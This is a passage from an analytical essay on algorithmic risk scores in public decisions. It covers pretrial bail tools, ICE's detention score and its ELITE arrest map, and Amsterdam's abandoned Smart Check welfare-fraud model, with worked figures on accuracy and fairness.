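The model might also have scored well by ignoring something that judges cared about, such as violence. The researchers checked other outcomes and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. The model could also reduce racial disparities while achieving these gains, and the gains remained when the researchers accounted for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' jobs and marriages. These tests make it less likely that the result depends on one badly chosen target variable, but they don't solve the problem of policing, because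 the crime categories all rely on arrests.

The study also found that judges often gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor and jail low-risk people charged with something serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of their error was inconsistency.

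### Judges, formulas and their critics

Supporters of risk scores can argue that judges also use proxies, which nobody can inspect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study in which judges setting bail relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation, and another in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many factors. A court can test a formula on thousands of old cases and change a threshold it finds unfair, but it can't do this with a judge's intuition. This argument is stronger for the PSA, whose factors are public, than for COMPAS, whose maker publishes little about how it works.

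ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that compiled the Broward data, found that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so. *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, an association of pretrial agencies, replies that later studies found ProPublica's analysis flawed and misleading. On race, much of the dispute is about whether to require calibration or equal false positive rates. The 20% figure is low partly because violent crime is uncommon, but it is still a strong reason not to jail anyone on the score alone.

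Most of these tools are also only moderately accurate. A review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that they gave a person who later had a new arrest or missed court a higher score than a person who did neither between 64% and 73% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, even though judges can see things that the algorithm can't. The few who did better paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Whether overrides help therefore depends heavily on which judges make them.

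### What happened when courts used the scores

Simulations such as the New York study let the model decide, whereas courts give a score to a judge, who may ignore it. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* covers more than 60,000 people in North Carolina. It reports that after the county adopted the PSA, it released more people without money bail, and missed court dates and new crime did not increase. However, Arnold Ventures funded the tool. The county also changed other policies and trained its judges at the same time, so the score may not have caused these results.

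Randomised trials avoid that problem. In Dane County, officials saw the PSA in a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin and colleagues found that seeing it changed decisions modestly. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest or similar incident, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA predicted risk poorly in the county and that bail deterred few people.

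Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), analyzing the same trial, found that the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, partly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. This seems to contradict Angelova and her co-authors, but they studied many judges in a different setting. The Dane County analysis covers a single judge (Harvard University, 2024), who may have been unusually good. With about 1,900 hearings, it could also have missed a change of two or three percentage points in rearrests.

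The Utah trial is larger, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, so Imai and colleagues could obtain everything the judges had read. Comparing the two trials shows how much the effect of a score depends on the place:

| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
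| PSA favoured release but the judge required cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA did not favour release but the judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Wisconsin the PSA was stricter than the judge, and in Utah it was far more lenient. The two places have different judges, defendants and frameworks for turning scores into recommendations. A county that adopts the PSA therefore can't assume it will jail fewer people just because Utah's judges released more.

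The published proportions imply that about 16% of defendants in Utah had a new arrest or citation within two years when the judge didn't see the PSA, and about 17% when the judge did. Chance could easily explain that difference. So the score led to more releases without a clear rise in recorded crime, although most defendants it favoured for release still had to post cash bail.

Judges elsewhere also often departed from the tools' recommendations. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that New York City judges don't follow the recommendations of the tool used there and depart from them unevenly across races. In one large Texas county, a new risk-assessment policy cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects so far. They found little sign of automation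 bias, since judges often overrode the tools.

Whether Utah's judges made better decisions with the PSA depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues calculated the answer for many possible weights. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better than those made without it. If that harm gets almost no weight, the advantage shrinks or disappears. County officials who have never considered what bail does to defendants and their families are in effect giving it a weight close to zero.

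## US immigration enforcement: the detention score and the arrest map

When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, an ICE officer decides whether to keep them locked up, and a supervisor reviews the decision. The arrested person may wait weeks before a judge looks at their case. Since 2013, officers have made this decision with a scoring system called the Risk Classification Assessment. ICE also uses ELITE, a map of people it might arrest.

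The law requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain convictions. The score matters most for the many others whose detention is optional. For them, regulations require ICE to consider whether the particular person is likely to flee or endanger the public.

### How the detention score works

Evans and Koulish (2020) published the scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* after years of freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. In the first version, the officer begins by recording any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness, a pregnancy or sole responsibility for a child. The software then checks whether the law requires detention and calculates two scores.

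The public safety score adds points for criminal history. A charge can count without a conviction, even if prosecutors have dropped it. An arrest for drunk driving or domestic violence adds 7 points. A total of 0 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 11 is medium, and 12 or more is high.

The flight score adds points for signs that a person may disappear, such as having no stable address, and subtracts points for ties to the community. Only a total of −5 or lower counts as low risk. A man who lives with his family (−1), has an American wife (−2), has spent at least six months at the same address (−1) and has a work permit (−1) scores −5. Without the permit, he scores −4, which is medium risk.

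The two risk levels together determine the recommendation when detention is optional:

| Flight risk | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
| Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
| High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond |

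An immigration bond works like cash bail. The software added the two scores and multiplied the total by $1,000, so someone with 4 points for public safety and 3 for flight risk got a recommended bond of $7,000. Owning property took a point off the flight risk score, so the same person with a house would have had a recommended bond of $6,000, although he could more easily afford the higher one.

Unlike the pretrial tools, this system accounts for the harm that detention can do to a detainee's children. In its first two years, the software did not recommend detaining a person with a special vulnerability unless the law required it. It recommended release if both risks were low and otherwise left the decision to a supervisor. But Evans and Koulish report that, by the government's figures, ICE detained 63% of the vulnerable people it could have released. When a case went to a supervisor, the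 software had no rule for how much weight to give a child's need for a parent.

### Adjusting the score to fit the supervisors

Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and their weights but received none. A pretrial tool that predicts arrests at least has a target variable that researchers can check. Koulish and Evans (2020) report in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that ICE instead judged its software by how often officers and supervisors overrode it.

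The override rate is a poor proxy for error. If supervisors often reject "release" but almost never reject "detain", a developer can lower the rate by making the software recommend detention more often, whether or not the people it scores are dangerous. Vice reports that staff overrode nearly 22% of the software's recommendations in its first year and 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014.

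The 2014 changes lowered the maximum score for low public safety risk from 4 to 3 and the minimum for high risk from 12 to 9. Two traffic offences in five years were now enough to classify someone as medium risk. But ICE also reduced the points for some offences, including petty theft.

In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with the date on which a person entered the country. The administration had decided to concentrate on deporting recent arrivals. The new rule largely ignored each person's family and home, though recent arrivals may on average have fewer reasons to stay in one place. The software also stopped recommending bond.

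### Removing "release"

After 5 June 2017, under President Trump, the software stopped recommending release for anyone. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quotes an official explanation that the change aligned ICE's processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement. An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the software, according to Above the Law (2018).

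The best figures on what followed come from *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), which analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office for a lawsuit. Among people whom the software rated low risk on both scores, ICE released or set bond for 47% before the change and about 4% after it. Bonds account for about 7 percentage points of the 47%, and the data do not show how many people paid them.

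Hausman's yearly totals also make it possible to calculate what happened in the months just before the change:

| Period | People rated low risk on both scores | Software recommended release | ICE released | ICE set bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 482 | 290 | 241 (50%) | 59 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 (23%) | 1 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 (42%) | 0 |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 (20%) | 1 |
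| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0 | 9 (3%) | 3 |

The change in recommendations can be only part of the reason decisions changed, although Hausman's declaration presents it as the cause. In early 2017, ICE detained about four fifths of this group while the software still recommended releasing almost all of them. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate for people with a low public safety risk rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. They argue that ICE treated this disagreement as a fault in the software and corrected it by removing "release" as a recommendation.

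After the change, the software usually made no recommendation for low-risk people in New York, although Government Executive reported that it always recommended detention. In 2018 it recommended detention for 19 of the 163 people rated low risk on both scores and sent the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE detained 158 of the 163. Restoring the old software would probably not have been enough to get most of them released, since supervisors had been rejecting its advice before the change.

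### How often officers overrode "detain"

The software itself affected detention decisions. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the sudden change in June 2017 to separate this effect from slower trends. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. ICE had also changed the flight scores and made the software refer far fewer cases to supervisors. The software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman could not determine how much each change contributed.

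Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time. They almost never overrode recommendations to detain, and this hardly changed when nearly everyone received that recommendation. In one study of criminal courts that Hausman cites for comparison, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

Automation bias alone doesn't explain this pattern, because officers who trusted the software too much would also have followed its recommendations to release people. Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may matter. They answer to supervisors, who became more likely after the change to overrule their decisions to release. Staff also have to give a written reason for disagreeing with the software, so officers who could once cite its recommendation when releasing someone now had to justify going against it.

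A defender of the change could say that voters had elected a president who promised stricter enforcement, and that ICE has wide discretion over detention. The software change applied the new policy quickly and in every office. But the regulations still required a decision about each person, and the public learned of the change only when Reuters reported it a year later. Hausman thinks ICE should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. Evans and Koulish call the resulting detention unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention on the grounds of flight risk and danger, and the software no longer measured either properly.

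### The New York lawsuit

The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE in February 2020, alleging that its New York office had a policy of releasing almost nobody. The Intercept (2020) reports their claim that people could not submit evidence or have a lawyer when ICE made the first decision, and that ICE did not tell them their risk levels. Someone the software had wrongly rated a high flight risk would not know there was anything to correct.

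According to the lawsuit, immigration judges later released about 40% of the people ICE detained. If 100 people each wait six weeks for a hearing and the judge then releases 40 of them, those 40 have spent a total of 240 weeks in jail. While they wait, they can lose their jobs and homes, and their children go without a parent. The 40% might not apply to everyone in detention, because detainees have to request a hearing, and those with a strong case or a lawyer may be more likely to request one.

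A court soon ordered ICE to consider release or bond in every case, and the two sides settled in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) sets out the terms. Officers must consider alternatives to detention, a person's vulnerabilities and, when setting bond, what the person can afford. They must document each assessment, and ICE must send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

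In March 2025 those lawyers went back to court. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they said that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. One release at that rate implies about 500 decisions. The 99.8% rate covers people at every level of risk, so it is not comparable with the 4% for low-risk people. Before June 2017, the office released 16% of everyone it assessed and set bond for another 13%, so the equivalent detention rate was about 71%.

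Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. According to Newsday, he found that from March 2022 to February 2025, only 0.8% of cases ended in release and 0.4% in a bond. Joe Biden was president for almost all of that time, so the practice had continued after the administration that removed "release" from the software left office.

The settlement required officers to consider release but set no minimum number of releases, so an officer could fill in the form and still detain everyone. A minimum release rate would have been hard to justify because the people ICE arrests vary from year to year, and a quota might have forced officers to release someone dangerous. The reporting requirement proved more useful because it gave the lawyers the evidence to return to court. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* says the judge ordered a compliance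 plan and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE fails to comply.

### ELITE's address score

The detention score applies to people ICE has already caught. ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) helps officers decide where to look for others. Palantir, which also developed the Maven Smart System, built it.

In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. According to the article, officers can fill a map with potential deportation targets, open a dossier on each person, and see a "confidence score" for the person's address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services.

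Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* says the score runs from 0 to 100 and represents how likely the person is to be at the address now. Officers can select one person, or draw a boundary around an area and see everyone listed inside it. They can also filter the results, for example by criminal history.

A score of 50 does not necessarily mean that officers will find the person on half their visits. ICE would have to compare past scores with the results of visits to know how often they do. Even if the address is correct, the person may be at work. If half the addresses with a score of 50 are correct and people are at home half the time, officers will find a quarter of the people they look for at those addresses.

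### Ten expected encounters or a tenth of one

If the scores are accurate probabilities, their sum is the number of people a team can expect to find, just as the sum gave the expected number of violations for the housing inspectors. The expected number is ten for a neighbourhood with twenty people at 50% each, and 0.1 for one person wanted for a serious violent crime who has a 10% address score.

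That sum doesn't account for how dangerous anyone is. ICE could multiply each probability by a weight for the seriousness of the case, but the violent suspect would need 100 times the weight of each person in the neighbourhood to equal the twenty together. Some people would find that reasonable, and others would say a team should choose the ten expected arrests. Without weights, the sum treats all the cases as equally serious, even if nobody at ICE thinks they are.

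Officers can avoid choosing the crowded neighbourhood by applying the criminal history filter before they look at the map. Whether they apply it first depends on what their superiors reward.

### What a quota does to the choice

Suppose a team has to make eight arrests a day. It has a list of people with serious convictions, and analysts have checked their addresses and scored each one at 90. The addresses are far apart, so the team can visit only five in a day. It could instead visit 16 addresses scored at 50 in one district of apartment blocks.

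| | Five checked addresses | Sixteen addresses in one district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrests | 4.5 | 8 |
| Expected visits that don't find the target | 0.5 | 8 |
| Residents disturbed on those visits, at three per home | 1.5 | 24 |

The quota makes the district the better choice, although the team would be looking for less serious offenders and would disturb 16 times as many people who were not targets. Checking the 16 addresses more carefully would spare many of those residents, but it would take hours the team could use to make arrests.

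The densest parts of the map may also contain more errors. If former tenants remain in the records, a building where people move often will appear to house more targets than it does. Choosing the densest areas then partly selects for old records, which is a case of regressional Goodhart. Lower confidence scores should correct for this if the software can identify which records are old.

Officers usually make civil immigration arrests without the judicial warrant they would need to enter a home. According to Biometric Update, this is why ELITE seems better suited to helping officers choose areas than to helping them enter particular houses. Officers can wait on pavements and in car parks for people to come out. If 20 of a district's 2,000 residents are on the map, officers who stop a resident at random have a 1% chance of stopping one of the 20.

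In January 2026 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, defended officers in Minneapolis who had asked bystanders to prove they were citizens. She said that ICE's enforcement was always targeted, but that officers might ask people near a target who they were and verify their answers. Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, answered that officers need reasonable suspicion to detain anyone even briefly, and that standing near an ICE operation is hardly a sign of being in the country illegally.

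A quota that counts every arrest equally gives officers a further reason to question bystanders, since arresting one who turns out to be deportable counts as much as arresting the person named on the map. The team could go to eight wrong addresses, arrest eight other people nearby and still report a successful day, so its superiors would have little reason to notice the errors.

Supporters of broad enforcement could argue that everyone in the country illegally is subject to deportation, and that making the most arrests per hour is a sensible use of public money. That objective is coherent, but it omits the citizens and legal residents whom officers question along the way, because stopping them takes a few minutes and does not reduce the team's arrest total. Counting only arrests of people named beforehand would remove the reward for stopping bystanders, but a team could still prefer twenty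 minor cases to a serious one.

### An address tool or a targeting tool

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE much more narrowly, as software that produces "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a consistent format. DHS says ELITE is not supposed to be a "principal basis" for decisions with legal effects. It therefore does not classify ELITE as "high impact", a category of AI subject to stricter federal rules.

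*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) contrasts this with news reports and sworn testimony from ICE officers, which indicate that ICE uses ELITE both to look for individuals and to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many people have some connection to an immigration case.

Both descriptions could be accurate. An officer may have an administrative warrant for a man before opening the map, and ELITE may only supply an address, which is not the legal basis for the arrest. But ICE cannot search on the same day for everyone it might deport. If a team goes to one neighbourhood because the map shows more people there, the address data helps determine which of them the team arrests and which bystanders it stops. The DHS classification seems to cover the decision about each person but not the earlier decision about where to send the team.

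Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say that the public record does not establish how accurate ELITE is, exactly which data it uses, how ICE trains officers to use it, or what human checks it requires. It is also unclear whether ELITE is contracted as a separate product or as part of the larger case-management system that Palantir runs for ICE. ICE could show how accurate ELITE is by publishing, for each range of scores, how often officers found the person they were looking for. To measure the effect on everyone else, it would also have to record whom officers stopped and how many of those people were already targets.

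Using health department records creates another risk. People who know that ICE may see their address could give a false one or avoid public health services, and their children might then miss treatment. False addresses would also send officers to other people's homes.

A federal law on matching records between agencies may give some protection. Where it applies, the government must notify a person and let him verify the information before acting against him. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no clear indication that anyone targeted through ELITE had received such a notice, but say it is uncertain whether the law covers the system. Even if it does, the notice would go to the person named in the record, so a family that has since moved into his old flat would get no warning before officers came looking for him.

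## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Outsiders can't tell how accurate ELITE is, but Amsterdam let journalists test its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check. The model scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

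### What counted as worth investigating

An investigator in Amsterdam can request a welfare applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall and in some cases visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

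The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people from going into debt by having to repay money they weren't entitled to, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. One city document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

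The target variable was whether an application was "investigation worthy", which is broader than fraud because an honest applicant can make a serious mistake on a form. City staff made this judgement, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. One official might refer an application with a missing bank statement to an investigator, while another might just phone the applicant and ask for the statement.

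The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If investigators had wrongly faulted one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. The records also covered only people someone had already found suspicious, much as courts see the later behaviour only of defendants they release. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

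The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. An older scoring system in Amsterdam had used gender, neighbourhood, education and parenthood. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

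### Which errors the city tried to equalise

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how a wrong fraud flag can harm a family. Amnesty International (2023) says that the national tax authority's use of a discriminatory algorithm to detect possible fraud contributed to the scandal. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. A family told to repay three years of benefits at €800 a month, for example, would owe €28,800 that it had already spent on childcare. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check screened people before the city paid them, so a wrong flag would more likely delay money than create a debt. But someone applying for social assistance may have nothing to live on while she waits.

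With that harm in mind, the city decided to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. Its measure was the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group and not, as in the false positive rate, only by those with nothing to investigate. Converting the percentages that Lighthouse Reports gives for the first version of the model into numbers of people shows the difference:

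| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating | 530 | 403 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Foreign nationals had a higher false positive share and false positive rate, but a flag on a Dutch national was more likely to be wrong. As with bail, a model generally can't equalise all of these measures when the groups have different base rates. The city argued that the share wrongly flagged reflects a model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

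Even if the city had met its chosen standard exactly, an individual foreign applicant could still have been worse off than a Dutch one. If the city had cut the false positive share for foreign nationals to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch nationals, a foreign applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. This is because, in the city's records, a smaller share of foreign applicants had nothing to investigate. Those records also depend on the staff's labels, so if an official wrongly labelled a foreigner's application "investigation worthy", a flag on it counted as correct.

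### Correcting the model by changing the weights

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

To correct the bias against migrants, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the records contain 100 applicants from each group, and staff labelled 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones "investigation worthy". The developers could count each of those 60 cases as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, so that both groups have 50. Among the remaining applicants, they would count each of the 40 non-Western ones as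 1.25 and each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83. Because both groups then have the same weighted number of "investigation worthy" cases, the model is less likely to treat features that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. This method doesn't require the nationality of anyone the model scores later.

In tests, reweighting almost removed the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between Dutch and foreign nationals grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that difference too. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

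Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, warned that the corrected model might still discriminate against groups such as migrant women. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5 of 100 migrant men, 25 of 100 migrant women, 25 of 100 other men and 5 of 100 other women. It has then wrongly flagged 30 men and 30 women, and 30 migrants and 30 non-migrants. A test that compares only men with women and migrants with non-migrants would show no difference, although the model wrongly flags migrant women five times as often as migrant men.

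### The live pilot

The city ran the pilot from April to August 2023, though Lighthouse dates its start to June. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or about 26%, according to the city's evaluation as reported in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling.

Before a flagged application could be fully investigated, a staff member went through a checklist of six questions, including whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The staff member could then send the case to an enforcement specialist or return it for normal processing. Çapkurt thinks this discretion probably kept the system outside the European ban on decisions based solely on profiling. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, staff could also refer an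 application that the model had not flagged.

The application form told people about Smart Check and let them opt out, but nobody did. They may have had no objection, or some may have worried that refusing would look suspicious when they were asking the city for money.

Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, while the applications it flagged were about as likely to be worth investigating as those flagged by caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports did not say how many investigations found something. Bodaar's figure allows a rough illustration. If caseworkers had flagged 7% of the 1,582 applications, they would have picked about 111. If half the flags were wrong in both cases, the caseworkers would have wrongly flagged about 55 people and the model about 204. Staff with the checklist would have cleared some of those people before a full investigation.

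City documents describe a better result. Çapkurt cites a letter in which the alderman for social affairs reported that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. openresearch.amsterdam, a site that describes the city's projects, also reports that false positives fell. A model that flags more applications may find more errors in total even if its flags are no more reliable, which might explain the alderman's claim but not a fall in false positives. Settling the matter would require the outcomes of the 408 flagged cases and of a comparable set that caseworkers had screened.

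Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, partly because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Suppose that when half of all applications are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application is one of them. If only 7% are, and applicants otherwise resemble those in the training data, the same score means a chance of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only applications with at least an even chance. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the model would have missed more errors.

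The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain:

| Who made the selection | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First model | Foreign nationals about 30% more often | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men still more often |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals more often | Women 22% more often |

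The reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but the developers did not use it to change the balance between men and women. Chance is another possible explanation. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. With such small numbers, the city could neither show that the model discriminated against women nor rule it out. De Zwart's hidden gaps would be even harder to find, because dividing the applicants by sex, nationality and parenthood would leave about 25 wrongly flagged people in each of the eight groups.

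Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman, stopped the project because he could not exclude discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and says the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. She is also vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for perhaps another 12 months. The city had spent roughly €535,000. Its projected savings would have covered that in less than three months, but the pilot had given it little reason to believe the projection.

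### What the Participation Council objected to

Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had told the city to stop. The council advised the city on welfare and work and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from organisations that represented them.

In late 2021, about two years after the design work began, the city presented Smart Check to the Council and asked for its advice on using the algorithm. Officials explained the model's purpose, its data and their analysis of bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says the Council wanted to know whether the system would help or harm recipients. The Council was still not persuaded after two more meetings.

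In March 2022 the Council advised the city to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The members said that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and criticised the lack of transparency and democratic control. They also considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have included about 47 fraudulent ones. Even if Smart Check had caught all of them, they would have made up only 12% of the 408 cases it flagged. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes that might leave people in debt.

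The developers responded to the advice by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias, but the project continued and the Council withdrew from the process. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. De Koning says there was too much emotion in the Council for it ever to have supported Smart Check, and that its members feared another scandal. But the Council's objection about proportionality concerned how many people's data the city should process to find a few cases of fraud, which a better bias test would not have resolved.

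The complaint about democratic control also had some basis. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, says councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. She felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide.

openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role and says that concerns like the Participation Council's ultimately led to the project's end. They may have made councillors more cautious. However, the city continued for more than a year and a half after the advice, and the reason Groot Wassink gave was the unresolved risk of discrimination. The Participation Council could get variables removed, but it had no power to stop the pilot. The city abolished the body in 2024.

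### The case that caseworkers are biased too

Officials had evidence that the existing process was also unfair. While testing Smart Check, they examined whom caseworkers had wrongly flagged and found more Dutch nationals and women. Cities rarely run this check before they deploy a model. The city government had already written to councillors about how it prevented bias in handling benefit applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020).

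Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that cancelling it returned applicants to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

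This is a good reason to examine caseworkers as closely as the model, but a weaker reason to keep Smart Check, because the pilot version seemed to wrongly flag the same groups as the caseworkers did and flagged more people overall. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the Participation Council had always said so.

### Equal treatment and the right to investigate

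A city can treat every group equally and still investigate too many people. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home. Dutch and foreign applicants were selected at the same rate, 100%, and officials entered the homes of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Random selection would also treat groups alike on average. No measure of bias can show whether officials should be looking through somebody's bathroom for a second toothbrush.

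De Zwart mainly questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do in future, which he thinks nobody can predict. This objection applies only partly to Smart Check, because the model estimated whether an application already on file contained an error, which an investigator could check. But the city would still have singled a person out because she resembled people it had investigated, which might be unfair to her even if the model was accurate.

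Supporters of profiling say authorities have too few staff to check everything by hand, so they have to choose what to check. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, accepts profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions. Amnesty International opposes using AI for these decisions at all. Many of the people affected seem to agree with Amnesty. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

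Whether recipients gain from more accurate selection also depends on what happens after an official finds a mistake. A city spokesperson said that Amsterdam had tried not to punish people for errors, but that the national system requires municipalities to do so. Under such rules, even a correct flag can harm someone who misunderstood a form. If the city could instead correct the form and pay the right amount, the same flag might save that person from a debt.

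De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but have not applied. It would still process personal data, so the Participation Council's concern about privacy would remain. But if the city used it only to send information, someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

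## Finding the people a system affects

Amsterdam knew whom to ask about Smart Check because welfare recipients sat on its Participation Council, but it asked them only after two years of design work. An organisation that plans raids or air strikes first has to work out whom its software will affect, and many of those people are not in its records.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

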